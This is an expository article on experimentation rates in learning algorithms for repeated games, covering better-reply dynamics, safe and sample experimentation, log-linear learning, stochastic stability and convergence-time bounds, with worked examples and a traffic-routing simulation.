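# Experimentation schedules in learning algorithms for games: fixed, decreasing and state-dependent exploration

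## What experimentation does in a learning rule

An experimentation schedule sets how often a player in a learning algorithm tries an action that the algorithm would not otherwise choose. Economists use such algorithms to explain how a population settles on a convention when nobody has worked out the game in advance. Engineers in distributed control use them to coordinate sensors, vehicles or network routers without a central computer. In both cases, several players repeat the same game and adjust their actions to what they observe. Players can stay stuck in a poor outcome if they never experiment, but frequent experimentation keeps disrupting good outcomes, so the algorithm's designer has to choose the rate carefully.

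### Games, better replies and getting stuck

A finite game has a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions. An action profile consists of one action for each player, and each player's payoff function assigns a number to every profile. In a repeated game, the players play the same game in rounds t = 0, 1, 2, .... In each round they all choose at once and receive their payoffs, and they may base their choices only on what they observed in earlier rounds. A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player could raise its own payoff by changing only its own action. The equilibrium is strict if every such change would lower that player's payoff.

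Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each receives 1 if both play A, 0.6 if both play B, and 0 if they differ. The profiles (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria, since a player who deviates alone from either one receives 0.

A better reply is a change of action that raises a player's payoff while the other players' actions stay fixed. Suppose a coin toss picks one of the two players each round, and that player takes a better reply if it has one. From a mismatched profile, the first player picked copies the other, so the toss decides whether the pair ends at (A, A) or (B, B). With a random starting profile, the pair ends at (B, B) half the time. It then never leaves, because a player who switches alone drops from 0.6 to 0, and reaching the better outcome, (A, A), would require both players to switch at once.

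Better replies eventually reach an equilibrium in this game because it is a potential game, meaning that a single function Φ of the action profile changes by exactly the payoff change of any player who deviates alone. Here the two players always receive the same payoff, so that payoff can serve as Φ, with value 1 at (A, A), 0.6 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere. Players in a potential game can also have different payoffs. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give a two-by-two game whose potential is 4 at one equilibrium and 2 at the other, although the second player earns 2 at the first and 4 at the second. The profile with the highest potential is always an equilibrium, but some players may prefer another profile.

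A better-reply path is a sequence of profiles in which each step changes one player's action and raises that player's payoff. In a potential game, the potential Φ rises at every step, so the path never returns to an earlier profile. If there are finitely many profiles, the path must end at one where no player has a better reply, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

In a weakly acyclic game, every profile has at least one better-reply path to a pure Nash equilibrium, though other paths may cycle. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the class with a game in which a row player chooses U, M or D and a column player chooses L, C or R. Both players receive 1 at (U, R). Only the row player receives 1 at (M, L) and (D, C), and only the column player receives 1 at (M, C) and (D, L). All other payoffs are 0, except that the row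 player receives 0.1 at (U, C).

From (M, L), the column player gains by moving to C. The row player then gains by moving to D, the column player by going back to L, and the row player by going back to M, which closes a loop. Play can leave the loop at (M, C), where the row player could also move to U. That move is a better reply even though it raises the row player's payoff from 0 to only 0.1, compared with 1 for D. From (U, C), the column player moves to R, and both players receive 1 at the game's only pure equilibrium.

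Definitions of weakly acyclic games differ on this point. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, requires a path of *best* replies to an equilibrium. The game above doesn't meet this requirement, because the best reply at (M, C) is always D. A theorem that uses one definition may therefore not apply to games that meet only the other. From here on, weak acyclicity means the definition with better replies.

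### Two ways of adding experiments

The first family of rules adds experiments to better replies at a fixed rate. In what Marden and colleagues call simple experimentation dynamics, each player keeps a baseline action and a baseline payoff. In each round it plays the baseline action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it draws an action uniformly at random from all its actions. If the draw produces a different action and the payoff beats the baseline payoff, the player adopts the new action and payoff as its baseline. Otherwise it keeps the old ones. A player who did not experiment replaces its baseline payoff with the payoff it just received.

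The number ε is the experimentation rate, called the exploration rate in many papers. A uniform draw can also pick the baseline action, so with two actions, a player with ε = 0.1 departs from its baseline in only 5 percent of rounds.

This rule is payoff-based, meaning a player needs only its own past actions and the payoffs it received. It does not have to see what the other players did or know how its payoff depends on their actions. Marden and colleagues have in mind problems such as route choice, where a driver experiences the congestion on the chosen road but learns nothing about the others.

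Log-linear learning, the second family, builds the noise into the choice itself. In each round one player, picked at random, may revise its action while everyone else repeats theirs. If the others' current actions are a₋ᵢ, player i picks action aᵢ with probability

P(aᵢ) = exp(β Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(β Uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The parameter β is the inverse temperature, and τ = 1/β is the temperature. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the player almost always picks a best reply. Lawrence Blume brought the rule into game theory in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), though random choice of this general kind has a much longer history in psychology; Blume traces it to work by Thurstone in 1927.

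Here β and the payoff lost by a mistake determine the experimentation rate. The probability of a suboptimal action decays exponentially with the payoff loss (Borowski and Marden, 2015). In the example, a player facing a partner who plays B picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.6β)), while a player facing A picks B with the smaller probability 1/(1 + exp(β)).

In a potential game the long-run behaviour of log-linear learning has an exact formula. Whatever the starting profile, the probability of finding the players at profile a converges to

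μ(a) = exp(β Φ(a)) / Σ exp(β Φ(a′)),

with the sum over all profiles a′. This is the stationary distribution, which physicists know as the Gibbs distribution. Checking it takes one step. Consider two profiles a and a′ that differ only in player i's action. Apart from common factors, the long-run flow from a to a′ is exp(β Φ(a)) × exp(β Uᵢ(a′)), and the flow back is exp(β Φ(a′)) × exp(β Uᵢ(a)). The two balance exactly when Φ(a′) − Φ(a) = Uᵢ(a′) − Uᵢ(a), which is the definition of a potential. Blume shows that the converse holds as well, so under the log-linear rule this pairwise balance occurs only in games with a potential.

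For the A/B game the formulas give the following values.

| β | Chance that a revising player picks A when its partner plays B | Long-run share at (A, A) | Long-run share at (B, B) | Long-run share mismatched | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

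Payoffs rise with β, but making β as large as possible is a bad idea because the long-run shares then take longer to apply, as the second column shows. At β = 10, a pair that starts at (B, B) hardly ever tries anything else.

Communication errors can add to the noise the designer chose. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies log-linear learning among players who receive their neighbours' actions over unreliable links. When players respond to payoffs averaged over the link errors, the errors change the stationary distribution only by scaling β. If each link flips one message in ten, β is multiplied by 0.8, so β = 5 behaves like β = 4.

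The exact formula requires that the revising player know the payoff each of its actions would give against the others' current play, and that only one player move at a time. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, describe the setting the formula needs as highly structured, and examine how far that structure can be relaxed while potential maximizers remain the long-run outcome.

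Metropolis learning, as Jaleel and Shamma (2018) call it in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, has the same stationary distribution as log-linear learning but takes less computation, because the revising player evaluates only one alternative action. The player draws that action at random and compares it with its current one. It switches for certain if the new action's payoff is at least as high, and otherwise with probability exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the drop in payoff. This makes it a noisy better-reply rule, rather than a noisy best-reply rule like log-linear learning.

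### What an experiment costs, and whom

If both players in the first family have A as their baseline and ε = 0.1, each plays B in 5 percent of rounds, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.904. With ε = 0.01, the average payoff is about 0.990, so the loss is roughly a tenth as large.

Now suppose both players have B as their baseline. A lone trial of A earns 0, and the player discards it. The pair leaves B only if both happen to play A in the same round, which has probability ε²/4. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this probability a hundredfold, from 0.0025 to 0.000025. A lower rate therefore slows the search for a better outcome much more than it improves play at a good one, and the imbalance grows with the number of players who have to experiment together.

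A single decision-maker choosing among slot machines also faces this kind of trade-off. Games are harder because the other players are experimenting too, so a player can try the same action twice and get different results even when payoffs have no random noise. At (A, A), a player who sticks to A receives 0 whenever its partner tries B. Under simple experimentation dynamics, the player's baseline payoff then drops to 0, so for one round its baseline is too low. If both players try B in the next round, the player receives 0.6, treats that as an improvement and adopts B, while its partner, whose baseline payoff is still 1, goes back to A.

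Experiments coincide often in large groups. Marden and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small road network with ε = 0.25 percent. At that rate, an average of 2.5 drivers draw a random route in each round, and only about 8 percent of rounds pass without any such draw. The traffic still approached equilibrium in their simulation, so this level of interference is tolerable, at least in a game where one driver more or less changes the congestion on a road very little. In the A/B game, by contrast, one player's experiment wipes out the other's whole payoff. But the players can leave (B, B) only through coincident experiments, so a designer could not simply forbid them.

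### Resistance and stochastic stability

A perturbed Markov chain describes this behavior mathematically. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. For log-linear learning the state is the action profile, and for the baseline rule it is the profile of baseline actions together with the baseline payoffs. The unperturbed chain is the rule without experiments. In the example it has at least two states that it can never leave, one at (A, A) and one at (B, B), and where it ends depends on where it starts. With experiments, the chain can reach every profile from every other, and the long-run shares no longer depend on the start.

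For small ε, the rule's behavior depends on how fast each transition probability vanishes. If the probability shrinks like a constant times ε^r, the transition has resistance r. A step that the unperturbed rule can take has resistance 0. When both players have B as their baseline, the joint trial of A has probability ε²/4, so its resistance is 2, one for each player who must experiment. Log-linear learning fits the same scheme with ε = exp(−β). The probability of picking A against B is then close to ε^0.6, so the resistance is 0.6, which is the payoff the player gives up.

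Experimentation acts like shaking a tray that holds a ball. The tray has two dents, one of depth 1 for (A, A) and one of depth 0.6 for (B, B), and the flat surface between them represents the mismatched profiles. A jolt must lift the ball by 0.6 to get it out of the shallow dent and by 1 to get it out of the deep one. The weaker the shaking, the rarer the larger jolts are relative to the smaller ones, so under weak shaking the ball spends nearly all its time in the deep dent. In the log-linear formula, the ratio of time at (A, A) to time at (B, B) is exp(0.4β), where 0.4 is the difference between the two depths and β rises as experimentation falls.

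A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the fixed experimentation rate goes to zero. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem for finding such states by adding up resistances. Later proofs organise this calculation into resistance trees. With two equilibria, it is enough to compare the resistance of leaving each one for the other. For log-linear learning in the example, leaving (A, A) has resistance 1 and leaving the other equilibrium has resistance 0.6, so only (A, A) is stochastically stable.

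The answer depends on the form of the noise as well as on the game. Suppose players still move one at a time, but the mover plays a best reply with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε, however much payoff the error loses. Blume calls this the "mistakes model". One mistake is now enough to leave either equilibrium, so both resistances are 1. The pair divides its time equally between (A, A) and (B, B) however small ε is, and the gap between 1 and 0.6 has no effect.

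It comes back in a larger population. If each of 100 players responds to the mix of actions in the whole population, A becomes the best reply once more than 37.5 percent play it. Then 38 mistakes are enough to move everyone from B to A, while moving them back takes 63. *The Evolution of Conventions* finds that in two-by-two games this kind of noise favours essentially the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium where everyone plays the action that does better against a partner equally likely to play either. Here that action is A, which earns an average of 0.5 against such a partner, compared with 0.3 for B. In other games the risk-dominant equilibrium can be the one with the lower payoff.

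Stochastic stability also doesn't describe how play reaches the stable states or how long that takes. Jaleel and Shamma make this point by comparing log-linear and Metropolis learning, which have the same stable states but can behave quite differently over the time horizons that matter in engineering.

The order of the two limits matters too. In the definition, play first runs forever at a fixed ε, and only then does ε shrink. Setting ε to zero at the outset gives the unperturbed rule, under which a pair at (B, B) stays there forever. The long-run benefit therefore comes from a small positive rate, and an actual system has to achieve that benefit in finite time.

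A designer therefore has three choices. The rate or temperature can stay fixed, but then experiments that no longer find anything cause a permanent loss. It can decrease over time so that play eventually settles, but the noise may fade while the pair is still at (B, B). Or it can depend on the state, meaning each player's own action, payoff or satisfaction. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) describes a rule of the third kind, in which a contented player stops experimenting once it receives the highest possible payoff. In the A/B game, two contented players at (A, A) would stop experimenting, while two at (B, B) would continue. This requires the players to know that 1 is the most they can get.

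## Choosing a fixed experimentation rate for better-reply learning

The simplest schedule keeps the experimentation rate ε the same in every round. Marden and colleagues analyse three payoff-based rules with a constant ε. Safe experimentation applies to games in which all players receive the same payoff, simple experimentation works in every weakly acyclic game, and sample experimentation also works when payoffs contain random noise. For each rule, they prove that a small enough ε makes the probability of equilibrium play as close to one as the designer wants. They do not work out how long this takes, and they name convergence rates as an important open topic.

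### Safe experimentation

In an identical-interest game, every player receives the same payoff U(a) at profile a, as in the A/B game. Each player stores its baseline action and the highest payoff it has received so far. The rule has four steps.

1. In round 0, each player picks an action at random and makes it the baseline.
2. In every later round, each player plays its baseline action with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it draws an action uniformly from its whole action set, which includes the baseline.
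3. If the payoff beats the highest one so far, the player makes the action it just played its baseline and stores the new payoff. Otherwise it changes nothing.
4. The players return to step 2.

Step 3 applies to every player, including those who did not experiment. Since all players receive the same payoff, they update in the same rounds, and their baselines together always form the best profile played so far. The payoff at that joint baseline therefore never falls, which is why Marden and colleagues call the rule safe.

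The theorem shows that, for any probability p below 1, if ε is small enough, the players are at an optimal equilibrium with probability at least p in every sufficiently late round. An optimal equilibrium is a profile with the highest common payoff.

The designer first picks p, then an ε small enough for that p, and then waits for a time that depends on ε. For any fixed ε, waiting longer cannot raise the probability to 1, because the players keep experimenting at the same rate forever.

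The proof is short and rests on two bounds. Let there be n players, and let |Aᵢ| be the number of actions player i has. Fix an optimal profile. In any round, player i plays its part of that profile with probability at least ε/|Aᵢ|, since it draws at random with probability ε and every action is equally likely in the draw. The players draw independently, so they all play their parts at once with probability at least

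q = (ε/|A₁|) × (ε/|A₂|) × … × (ε/|Aₙ|).

This holds whatever happened earlier, so the chance that they miss the optimum in all of the first t rounds is at most (1 − q)^t, which goes to zero. Once they have hit it, no payoff can beat the stored one, and the baselines never change again. From then on, all n players play their baselines with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Together, the bounds put the probability of optimal play in round t at no less than

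[1 − (1 − q)^t] × (1 − ε)^n.

The designer chooses ε so that (1 − ε)^n exceeds p, and a large enough t does the rest.

The baselines therefore settle with probability one, although play continues to vary around them. The remaining loss disappears only if the experiments stop or gradually die out, and Marden and colleagues give a separate condition for a rate that decreases over time.

### Five players with three actions each

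For five players with three actions each, the bounds give the following numbers. The values in the third column are for a single optimal profile. They are higher than the guarantee because a random draw returns the baseline action a third of the time, so a player leaves its baseline with probability 2ε/3 rather than ε.

| ε | Guaranteed share of rounds at the optimum once found, (1 − ε)⁵ | Exact share | Worst-case average wait, (3/ε)⁵ rounds |
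|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 13% | 7,776 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 71% | 2.4 × 10⁷ |
| 0.01 | 95% | 97% | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

At one round per second, the wait is about nine months at ε = 0.1 and about 77,000 years at ε = 0.01. Cutting the rate tenfold multiplies the wait by 100,000 because all five players have to draw the right action in the same round. If the designer wants p = 0.9, a rate of 0.01 is small enough, because 0.95 is more than 0.9, but the combined bound reaches 0.9 only after about 7 × 10¹² rounds.

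Typical waits are much shorter than the bound, which counts only rounds in which all five players jump to the optimum together, whereas safe experimentation keeps every improvement along the way. Suppose the common payoff is the number of players who have chosen their own correct action. Then each player can find its correct action alone, while the others' baselines preserve the gains already made. Even if all five start out wrong, they need at most about 90 rounds on average at ε = 0.1 and about 700 at ε = 0.01, so here the lower rate lengthens the wait by a factor of about eight.

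Some games attain the bound. Suppose the five players each receive 1 if all play the first action, 0.6 if all play the second, and 0 otherwise. Once they have settled on the second action, any departure by fewer than five of them earns 0, so they can improve only when all five try the first action in the same round. The speed of learning depends on the largest number of players who must experiment together to make an improvement. If that number is two and ε = 0.01, a particular pair of experiments takes about 300², or 90,000, rounds to occur.

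The same obstacle arises in other rules with independent experiments. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, study symmetric games in which learners update their estimates only when they all happen to choose the same action. If each of N players draws uniformly from m actions with probability ε, the probability that they all choose a particular action that none of them currently favours is (ε/m)^N. A shared random seed avoids this by making the players experiment with the same action in the same round. The number of samples required then grows only as a power of the logarithm of N. But a shared seed is a form of coordination, and Marden and colleagues designed their rules to work without any.

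### Simple experimentation

Safe experimentation can fail when payoffs differ between players. In the weakly acyclic game with rows U, M and D and columns L, C and R, play could start at (M, L), where the row player receives 1 and the column player 0. The column player tries C, receives 1 and adopts it. The row player now receives 0 but still remembers its earlier payoff of 1. No payoff in the game is higher than 1, so neither player changes its baseline again, and they stay at (M, C), which is not an equilibrium.

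Simple experimentation avoids this because the stored payoff of a player who did not experiment can fall. At (M, C) the row player stores 0, so a lone trial of U, which yields 0.1, is enough to make it switch. The players can then follow better replies to the equilibrium at (U, R). If the row player tries D first, play may go round the loop again, but it can leave the loop each time it returns to (M, C).

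Marden and colleagues prove the same kind of result for any weakly acyclic game. For any p below 1, if ε is small enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability at least p in every sufficiently late round. The equilibrium need not be a good one. In the A/B game, a pair that always played (B, B) would satisfy the theorem.

The result holds because, when ε is small, players leave a non-equilibrium much faster than an equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, one experiment by the right player can move the baselines along a better-reply path, and its probability is proportional to ε. At an equilibrium, a player who experiments alone gains nothing. The experiment can lower the other players' stored payoffs, but these recover in the next round if nobody experiments then. Moving the baselines takes at least two experiments, in the same round or in close succession, so the probability is of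 order ε² or less. A tenfold cut in ε therefore makes the players about ten times slower to leave a non-equilibrium and at least about a hundred times slower to leave an equilibrium. Marden and colleagues use resistance trees to turn this comparison into a proof.

The baselines can leave an equilibrium, whereas under safe experimentation they never leave the optimum. So (1 − ε)^n is no longer a guarantee, and the theorem gives no formula for how small ε must be. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) describes play as being at equilibrium in a very high proportion of periods without necessarily converging to it.

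Players can do better if they know which of their actions are better replies to the last profile. *Convergence to Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria Under Simple Learning Rules* (La and Pal, 2015) studies a rule in which a player with better replies switches to each of them with some positive probability and otherwise keeps its current action. A player with no better replies always keeps its current action. In a weakly acyclic game, players who follow this rule reach a pure equilibrium with probability one and stay there. The chance that they have not reached one after t rounds is at most C × ηᵗ, for some constant C and some η below 1. They need no experiments, so they suffer no permanent loss from experimenting, although they too can end up at (B, B) for good. If the players keep misjudging their better replies at some small rate, the paper shows only that they play an equilibrium with high probability,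 much as under a fixed ε.

### Sample experimentation for noisy payoffs

When payoffs are noisy, a single lucky payoff can lead a player using simple experimentation to adopt a worse action. Under sample experimentation, players collect many payoffs before they change their baseline actions. The algorithm divides time into exploration phases of m rounds, and each player keeps one baseline action for a whole phase.

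1. In each round of the phase, the player plays its baseline action with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it picks one of its other actions at random, so here ε is exactly the rate at which it leaves the baseline.
2. At the end of the phase, the player computes the average payoff it received from each action. An action it never tried gets a value below any possible payoff.
3. It lists the actions whose average beats the baseline's average by at least a tolerance δ.
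4. If the list is empty, it keeps its baseline. Otherwise it keeps the baseline with probability ω, called the inertia, and with probability 1 − ω it switches to a random action from the list.

Inertia stops the players from repeatedly switching at the same time and staying mismatched. If the baselines in the A/B game are A and B, both players have a better reply. If both switch at the end of the phase, they are mismatched again. With ω = 0.5, exactly one of them switches half the time, and their baselines then match.

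The theorem comes with explicit conditions. Let α be a number smaller than the gap between any two different payoffs a player can receive, and scale all payoffs to fit in a range of length 1. The tolerance δ must lie between 0 and α, and ε must be small enough that

1 − (1 − ε)^n < min{(α − δ)/4, δ/4, 1 − p}.

If m is then large enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability at least p in every sufficiently late round. Marden and colleagues prove this first for exact payoffs and then for payoffs with independent noise that averages zero.

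The left-hand side is the probability that at least one player experiments in a given round. Longer phases average out the noise, but they don't remove the shift in the average caused by other players' experiments. The condition on ε keeps this shift small compared with δ and α − δ, so that true better replies, and no other actions, exceed the tolerance.

In the A/B game the payoffs are 0, 0.6 and 1, so α can be just under 0.4. With δ = 0.2, ε has to stay below about 0.025 for targets up to p = 0.95, and below about 0.005 for p = 0.99. The theorem does not give the required phase length. At ε = 0.02, a phase of 1,000 rounds contains about 20 trials of the other action. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average payoff is about 0.07, compared with about 0.02 for a phase of 10,000 rounds.

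When the pair is at (B, B), A's average payoff is about 0.02 and B's is about 0.59. For A to clear the tolerance, about four in five of a player's trials of A would have to coincide with its partner's. Longer phases make this even less likely, so averaging over them protects the players from noise but also makes them more likely to stay at the worse equilibrium.

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, objects that rules of this kind handle noise only in a limited way because they require synchronised exploration phases. The proof does assume that all phases start together and have the same length, so that nobody's baseline changes while another player is sampling. Marden and colleagues had already argued that inertia makes this assumption unnecessary, because with positive probability everyone keeps the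 same baseline long enough for any one player to finish a fair comparison. Their argument answers the objection in principle, but they only sketch it and do not estimate how much longer unsynchronised players would take.

### The traffic-routing simulation

The road network in the 1,000-driver simulation by Marden and colleagues is a version of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey worse. An upper and a lower route, each made of two roads, connect the start to the finish. One road on each route has a delay of k/1000 when k drivers use it, and the other always has a delay of 1. A middle road with no delay connects the two routes halfway, so a driver can take both of the roads whose delay depends on traffic.

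At equilibrium, all 1,000 drivers take the middle road. Each trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 units, for a total of 2,000. If half the drivers took the upper route and half the lower, each trip would take only 1.5 units, for a total of 1,500. But any driver could then save almost half a unit by switching to the middle road.

With simple experimentation at ε = 0.25 percent, the number of drivers on each of the two variable roads and the middle road approached 1,000 within the 10,000 simulated rounds, while the number on each of the other two roads approached zero. Each driver chose a random route only about 25 times over those rounds. The game suits this rule because drivers can find the better route one at a time, without needing others to experiment simultaneously.

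The traffic counts are also a looser test than the theorem's criterion, which concerns the exact profile in a given round. For a 95 percent chance that none of the 1,000 drivers draws a random route in a round, ε would have to be about 0.005 percent, or about one experiment per driver every 20,000 rounds. This is a fiftieth of the simulated rate.

A second run added tolls to steer drivers to the better outcome. The toll on a road with k users was (k − 1) × [c(k) − c(k − 1)], where c(k) is the road's cost with k users, so each driver paid for the delay it imposed on the others. With the same ε, about 500 drivers ended up on each of the four outer roads, and total congestion fell to about 1,500. Tolls of this form always make the best outcome an equilibrium, but in other networks worse equilibria can remain.

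The last comparison added noise with a variance of 0.1 to each driver's payoff. Simple experimentation kept ε at 0.25 percent. Sample experimentation used the same ε, with δ = 0.002, ω = 0.85 and phases of 500,000 rounds. It ran for about 60 phases, or about 30 million rounds. The equilibrium route dominated under both rules, although the noise disturbed simple experimentation more.

The sample run's settings are far outside the theorem's conditions. Costs in this game move in steps of 0.001, so δ = 0.002 is larger than α. The theorem would also require ε to be below roughly one in 16 million, but the run used one in 400. In a phase, each driver tries each alternative route about 400 times, which leaves a standard error nearly eight times the tolerance. The rule still worked, probably because the proof allows for one player's experiment changing another's payoff by the full range, whereas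 here one driver changes the cost of a road by only a thousandth.

### Signs of a rate that is too high or too low

When the rate is too high, payoffs fluctuate and their average stays well below the players' best recorded payoffs. In the five-player game that pays 1 only if all choose the first action, safe experimenters at ε = 0.1 average about 0.71 even after all of them have recorded a payoff of 1. Under simple experimentation, the baselines also keep changing because players judge their trials while others are experimenting. With five players and three actions, a player's trial is undisturbed by the others 97 percent of the time at ε = 0.01 and 76 percent at ε = 0.1, but only 20 percent at ε = 0.5.

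A rate that is too low is harder to notice, because payoffs are steady and baselines rarely change, as they would at the optimum. Repeated runs from different random starts can reveal the problem if they settle at different payoffs. In the A/B game under safe experimentation with ε = 0.01, a pair at (B, B) needs 40,000 rounds on average to find (A, A), so about 44 percent of runs from random starts would still have B as the baseline after 5,000 rounds. At ε = 0.1, the average wait is 400 rounds, and almost no run would still have B as the baseline after 5,000.

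## Choosing a fixed temperature for log-linear learning

Basic log-linear learning has no separate experimentation rate, so the designer sets only the inverse temperature β. Raising β improves long-run play but makes players slower to leave a worse equilibrium. Both effects have exact formulas in the A/B game.

### Accuracy and waiting time in the A/B game

By the formula for the stationary distribution, the long-run probability of (A, A) is

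μ(A, A) = exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(0.6β) + 2].

To find the waiting time, suppose the pair starts at (B, B). A revising player picks A against B with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(0.6β)), so the pair leaves (B, B) after 1/p rounds on average. The pair is then mismatched, and each player is equally likely to revise next. If the player on B revises, that player switches to A with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which brings the pair to (A, A). If the player on A revises, that player goes back to B with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the pair stays mismatched for another round.

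Let h be the expected number of rounds to reach (A, A) from (B, B), and g the expected number from a mismatched profile. Then

h = 1/p + g,

g = 1 + ½(1 − p)h + [1 − ½r − ½(1 − p)]g,

and the solution is

h = 3 + 2 exp(0.6β) + exp(−0.4β) + 2 exp(−β).

Swapping the two payoffs gives the time for the return trip.

| β | Long-run probability of (A, A) | Average rounds from (B, B) to (A, A) | Average rounds from (A, A) to (B, B) |
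|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 43 | 307 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 810 | 44,000 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 325,000 | 970 million |

For large β, the wait is close to 2 exp(0.6β). The coefficient 0.6 is the resistance of leaving (B, B), and the factor is 2 because about half of all departures return directly to (B, B). Raising β from 10 to 20 increases the long-run probability by less than two percentage points but multiplies the wait by about 400.

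A higher β can therefore give a worse result in the time available. After 1,000 rounds from (B, B), the pair is at (A, A) with probability 0.87 at β = 5, about 0.70 at β = 10 and 0.003 at β = 20. The probability at β = 10 overtakes that at β = 5 after about 1,700 rounds. Cooling schedules, which start with a low β and raise it, are meant to avoid the need to choose a single value.

### A bound for every potential game

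Maddux and colleagues prove the first bound on the number of rounds that holds for potential games in general. They call a result ε-efficient if the expected potential is within ε of its maximum. Here ε is the loss of potential the designer will accept, not an experimentation rate. In their theorem, only β controls how much the players experiment.

The theorem covers N players with k actions each, where k is at least 4 and the payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the gap between the highest potential and the next highest value, and let S be the number of profiles whose potential is within ε/2 of the maximum. The players need

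β ≥ log[(4/ε − 1)(k^N − S)/S] / max{ε/2, Δ},

and the expected potential is then within ε of its maximum after

(25 N² k⁵ / 16π²) × e^(4β) × [log log k^N + log β + 2 log(4/ε)]

rounds, whatever the starting profile.

The condition on β is easiest to understand when ε/2 is smaller than Δ, because the S profiles are then exactly the potential maximizers. In the stationary distribution, any other profile has at most exp(−βΔ) times the probability of a maximizer. There are k^N − S other profiles, and the required β reduces their combined probability to ε/4. The rest of the tolerance covers the difference between the players' current distribution and the stationary one.

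The factor e^(4β) comes from two worst-case probabilities. The long-run probability of the rarest profile can be as low as e^(−β)/k^N, which contributes one factor of e^β. The probability of a revising player's least likely choice can be as low as e^(−β)/k, and the proof cubes this probability, which contributes the other three.

With the required β, the number of rounds grows roughly as (k^N/ε)^(4/max{ε/2, Δ}). The paper's summary of the theorem omits the 4 in the exponent, but the explicit bound includes it. If Δ is fixed and ε shrinks below it, the bound grows only as a power of 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially. The exponent is still 10 when Δ = 0.4, and it is 8/ε when Δ is below ε/2.

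Adding two useless actions, C and D, to the A/B game shows how conservative the bound is. Any profile containing C or D has payoff 0, and now k = 4, N = 2 and Δ = 0.4. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires β ≈ 15.9 and guarantees success after about 3 × 10³¹ rounds. A pair that starts at (B, B) needs about 20,000 rounds with this β, and only about a hundred with β = 6. The theorem shows how the time scales, but a designer who took β from it would wait far longer than necessary. Maddux and colleagues leave lower bounds, which would show how much of the gap is avoidable, to future work.

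The bound also grows exponentially with the number of players, since the required β is proportional to N. No analysis can remove this growth for all potential games. Any function of the players' actions can serve as a common payoff, and therefore as a potential, so a rule that always came close to the maximum quickly would be a fast method for optimizing arbitrary functions. Maddux and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems believed to have none.

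Without that belief, the search can take very long. In a game with thirty players and two actions each, there are about a billion profiles. If all players receive 1 at a single secret profile and 0 everywhere else, the revising player learns the payoff of at most one new profile per round, so finding the right one takes about half a billion rounds on average at any temperature.

### Games with more structure

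Learning can be faster when the game restricts the form of the potential. In a symmetric game, payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action. A hundred players with four actions each have about 10⁶⁰ action profiles but only 176,851 possible sets of these counts.

*Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Shah and Shin, 2010) shows that standard log-linear learning may need an inverse temperature β that grows in proportion to the number of players n. The paper considers a potential that depends on the share of players choosing each action and stays between fixed limits as n grows, so one player's switch changes the potential by an amount of order 1/n. Far more profiles have an even split of actions than a lopsided one. If β grows more slowly than n, the number of evenly split profiles outweighs the potential, and the players spread themselves evenly whatever their payoffs.

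Suppose 100 players choose between two actions and the potential is the share choosing the first. Each player gains 0.01 by choosing it. At β = 10, a revising player chooses the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 52 percent. Raising the average share to 90 percent requires β ≈ 220, or β ≈ 2,200 with 1,000 players.

Such a high β does no harm in this game, because every switch to the first action is an improvement and the players settle once each has revised, but it slows learning when the potential has a valley. Shah and Shin construct a two-action game in which the potential is 1 when everyone plays the second action, below 0 when a third of the players have switched to the first, and 2 when everyone has switched. If everyone starts with the second action, the players have to cross the valley, which takes time of order exp(β) or more. Since β has to be proportional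 to n, this time is exponential in n.

Their remedy is a state-dependent revision clock that lets players using rarely chosen actions revise more often, which cancels the advantage of evenly split profiles. The required β then no longer depends on n. If the potential changes smoothly with the shares, the time to come within ε of the maximum grows as n log log n. This time is measured on the players' clocks, and each unit contains about n revisions, so the number of individual revisions grows roughly as n².

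However, the constant in front is enormous. For the example with the share of players on the first action and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires β ≈ 175, and the bound contains a factor of e^(3β), about 10²²⁸. Maddux and colleagues drop the smoothness condition for the same modified rule and get a bound polynomial in both n and 1/ε for a fixed gap Δ, although the power of n rises with the number of actions.

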